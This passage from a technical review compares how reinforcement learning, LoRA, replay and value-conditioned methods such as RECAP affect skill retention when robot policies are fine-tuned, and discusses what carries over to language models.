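GRPO performed poorly in that experiment but did well in *Simple Recipe Works*, which also tested retention. Hu, Shim and colleagues used GRPO and LoRA to train robot models on one task after another, without access to data from earlier tasks. The tasks required a robot to find objects from descriptions of their location. In the table, forgetting is the average fall in success on a task after the model had learned it.

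| Training | Success on trained tasks | Forgetting | Success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.9% | – | 51.5% |
| GRPO with LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 points | 57.1% |
| GRPO without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 points | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.9% | 78.7 points | 1.1% |

With LoRA, the model improved on the training tasks and kept its skill at untrained tasks. It lost nearly all its skills without LoRA, so on-policy data and a policy gradient were not enough to protect them. That run's low score on the training tasks suggests that the model collapsed altogether instead of trading old skills for new ones. A 12-million-parameter robot policy also lost all its skill at untrained tasks, even with reinforcement learning.

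A version of LoRA that allowed updates about as complex as those of full fine-tuning showed only 0.6 points of forgetting, so LoRA's protection did not seem to come simply from restricting updates to a few directions. Full fine-tuning changed some layers much more than others, which Hu and colleagues think may have overwritten earlier knowledge. Models that generate continuous movements often needed tighter limits on their updates.

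Other robot studies, including the drawer test by Shenfeld and colleagues, also show that supervised training on new data alone is risky. *VLA-OPD* (2026) reports that success on some untrained tasks approached zero after supervised fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning and distillation on the model's own attempts largely avoided this collapse.

Replaying old demonstrations can greatly reduce forgetting in supervised training. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 points when one robot model learned ten tasks in sequence. Including a sample of old data in each task's training eliminated this drop. A few further training steps could also restore skills that seemed lost, so failing a test does not always mean the model has lost the knowledge. *RECALL* (2026) likewise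 found severe forgetting when a robot trained only on recordings of how to recover from its mistakes. With replay, the robot succeeded in 95.6% of the retained tasks and 49.2% of the tasks for which it had new recordings.

### Value functions that select, filter or condition actions

A robot can also use a value function to choose among actions proposed by a pretrained policy, rather than among all possible actions. In *SeeQ* (2026), the policy proposes several short sequences of movements, a Q-function scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change. As with blockwise guidance of a language model, a good movement that the policy almost never proposes will remain rare.

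*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) instead conditions the policy on value. Its method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections to train a value function that predicts how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failed attempts. During training, the model's input includes the text "Advantage: positive" if an action improves the expected outcome by more than a set threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to imitate all the actions with these labels, and the developers then run it with the positive label.

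By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model would then follow the policy

π(a|positive) = π_data(a) · P(positive|a) / P(positive)

where π_data is the mixture of behaviours in the training data. If half of the actions in a situation count as positive, the label can at most double an action's probability. An action that occurs once in a million times would rise to no more than two in a million, however high its estimated value. RECAP therefore prevents sudden jumps of the kind a greedy policy can make. But the limit is relative to the data, not the pretrained model, and people can introduce new behaviour through corrections, which always receive the positive label.

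The value function also avoids the downward spiral because it learns from the observed results of complete attempts rather than from its own estimates of later values. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is less optimal than an off-policy Q-function, but they found it simple and reliable.

RECAP more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version that had not learned from the robots' own experience. In a test of whether RECAP could remove one specific mistake, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up in 97% of attempts.

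On a simpler laundry task, Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with PPO and advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions but gives good ones more weight. All three used the same stored data. RECAP completed far more folds per hour than either alternative. PPO remained stable only with very small policy changes, which limited how much it could improve.

RECAP made better use of stored data than PPO in this comparison, but PPO normally trains on fresh attempts. The robot model also generates continuous movements through a process that does not provide exact action probabilities, so PPO's update had to use approximations. These results therefore do not show that value-based training beats on-policy PPO in general.

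Amin and colleagues start every round of training from the pretrained model to help avoid drift. In each round, they retrain the value function and the policy on all the data collected for the task. Changes to the weights therefore do not accumulate, though errors from one round can still affect the data for the next. They measure speed and success on the trained tasks, so their results cannot be compared with the retention scores in *Simple Recipe Works*.

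In *Value as Memory* (2026), a separate value network estimates the robot's progress, and the policy receives that network's past estimates as an extra input. This lets the policy react when progress stalls, but it does not automatically choose the action with the highest value.

### Which lessons carry over to language models

Language models that act over many steps could also lose skills they need late in a task. Suppose a programming assistant is good at fixing bugs but must first learn an unfamiliar search tool. While it keeps failing with the tool, updates could weaken its ability to fix bugs before it reaches that step. A KL penalty on the assistant's own attempts would, like kickstarting, do little to protect its behavior on text it never reaches. Training on examples of the base model's bug fixes would protect that skill more directly, much as pretraining text did in InstructGPT.

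An incorrect Q-value scale could also harm a language model if developers train a conservative value head on a fixed dataset and then continue with new samples. A warm-up would take little compute, because the base model can quickly write several thousand answers. KLQ should be less vulnerable, since all tokens in a state start with the same value and training uses the model's own answers. Q♯ learns from the outcomes of answers, so it has no conservative penalty to make its values too low. None of the robot studies described here tested these predictions.

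RECAP's advantage over PPO may not carry over to language models, which provide exact token probabilities and can easily generate many new answers. Each attempt on a real robot takes time and often human help. Policy gradients are therefore easier to use with language models, and reusing old data saves less time and effort.

Errors in a Q-function's estimates for untried actions could be more damaging in language than in these game and robot experiments. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so an agent can try each one many times in common situations. Robot movements are continuous, but two slightly different arm positions often have similar results, which helps a Q-function estimate untried actions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and replacing "is" with "isn't" can reverse an answer.

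Feedback is also often more frequent in games and robotics than in language-model training. NetHack awards points throughout the game, and RECAP's reward counts every step, so its value function can learn to detect a mistake before the attempt ends. Language models often receive one score for a whole answer, which makes it harder to learn which token caused a failure. Some robot tasks, including those in *Simple Recipe Works*, are closer to the language-model case because they give a reward only for success.

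Pretrained game-playing and robot policies differ from chatbots most in what they can lose during fine-tuning. An agent trained for one game or one robot task has no medical knowledge, refusals or stated confidence to preserve. Even a large robot model has usually lost much of its general language ability before reward training begins. Testing a robot on unfamiliar objects cannot show how fine-tuning would change a chatbot.

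Larger models may resist interference better. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu and colleagues estimated how strongly updates for a new task would disturb pretrained skills, on a scale from 0 to 1. The large robot model scored 0.02 and the 12-million-parameter policy scored 0.16. But size does not guarantee retention. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained vision-language models on recent tasks chosen to be unfamiliar to them, and its results challenge the view that reinforcement learning naturally prevents forgetting.
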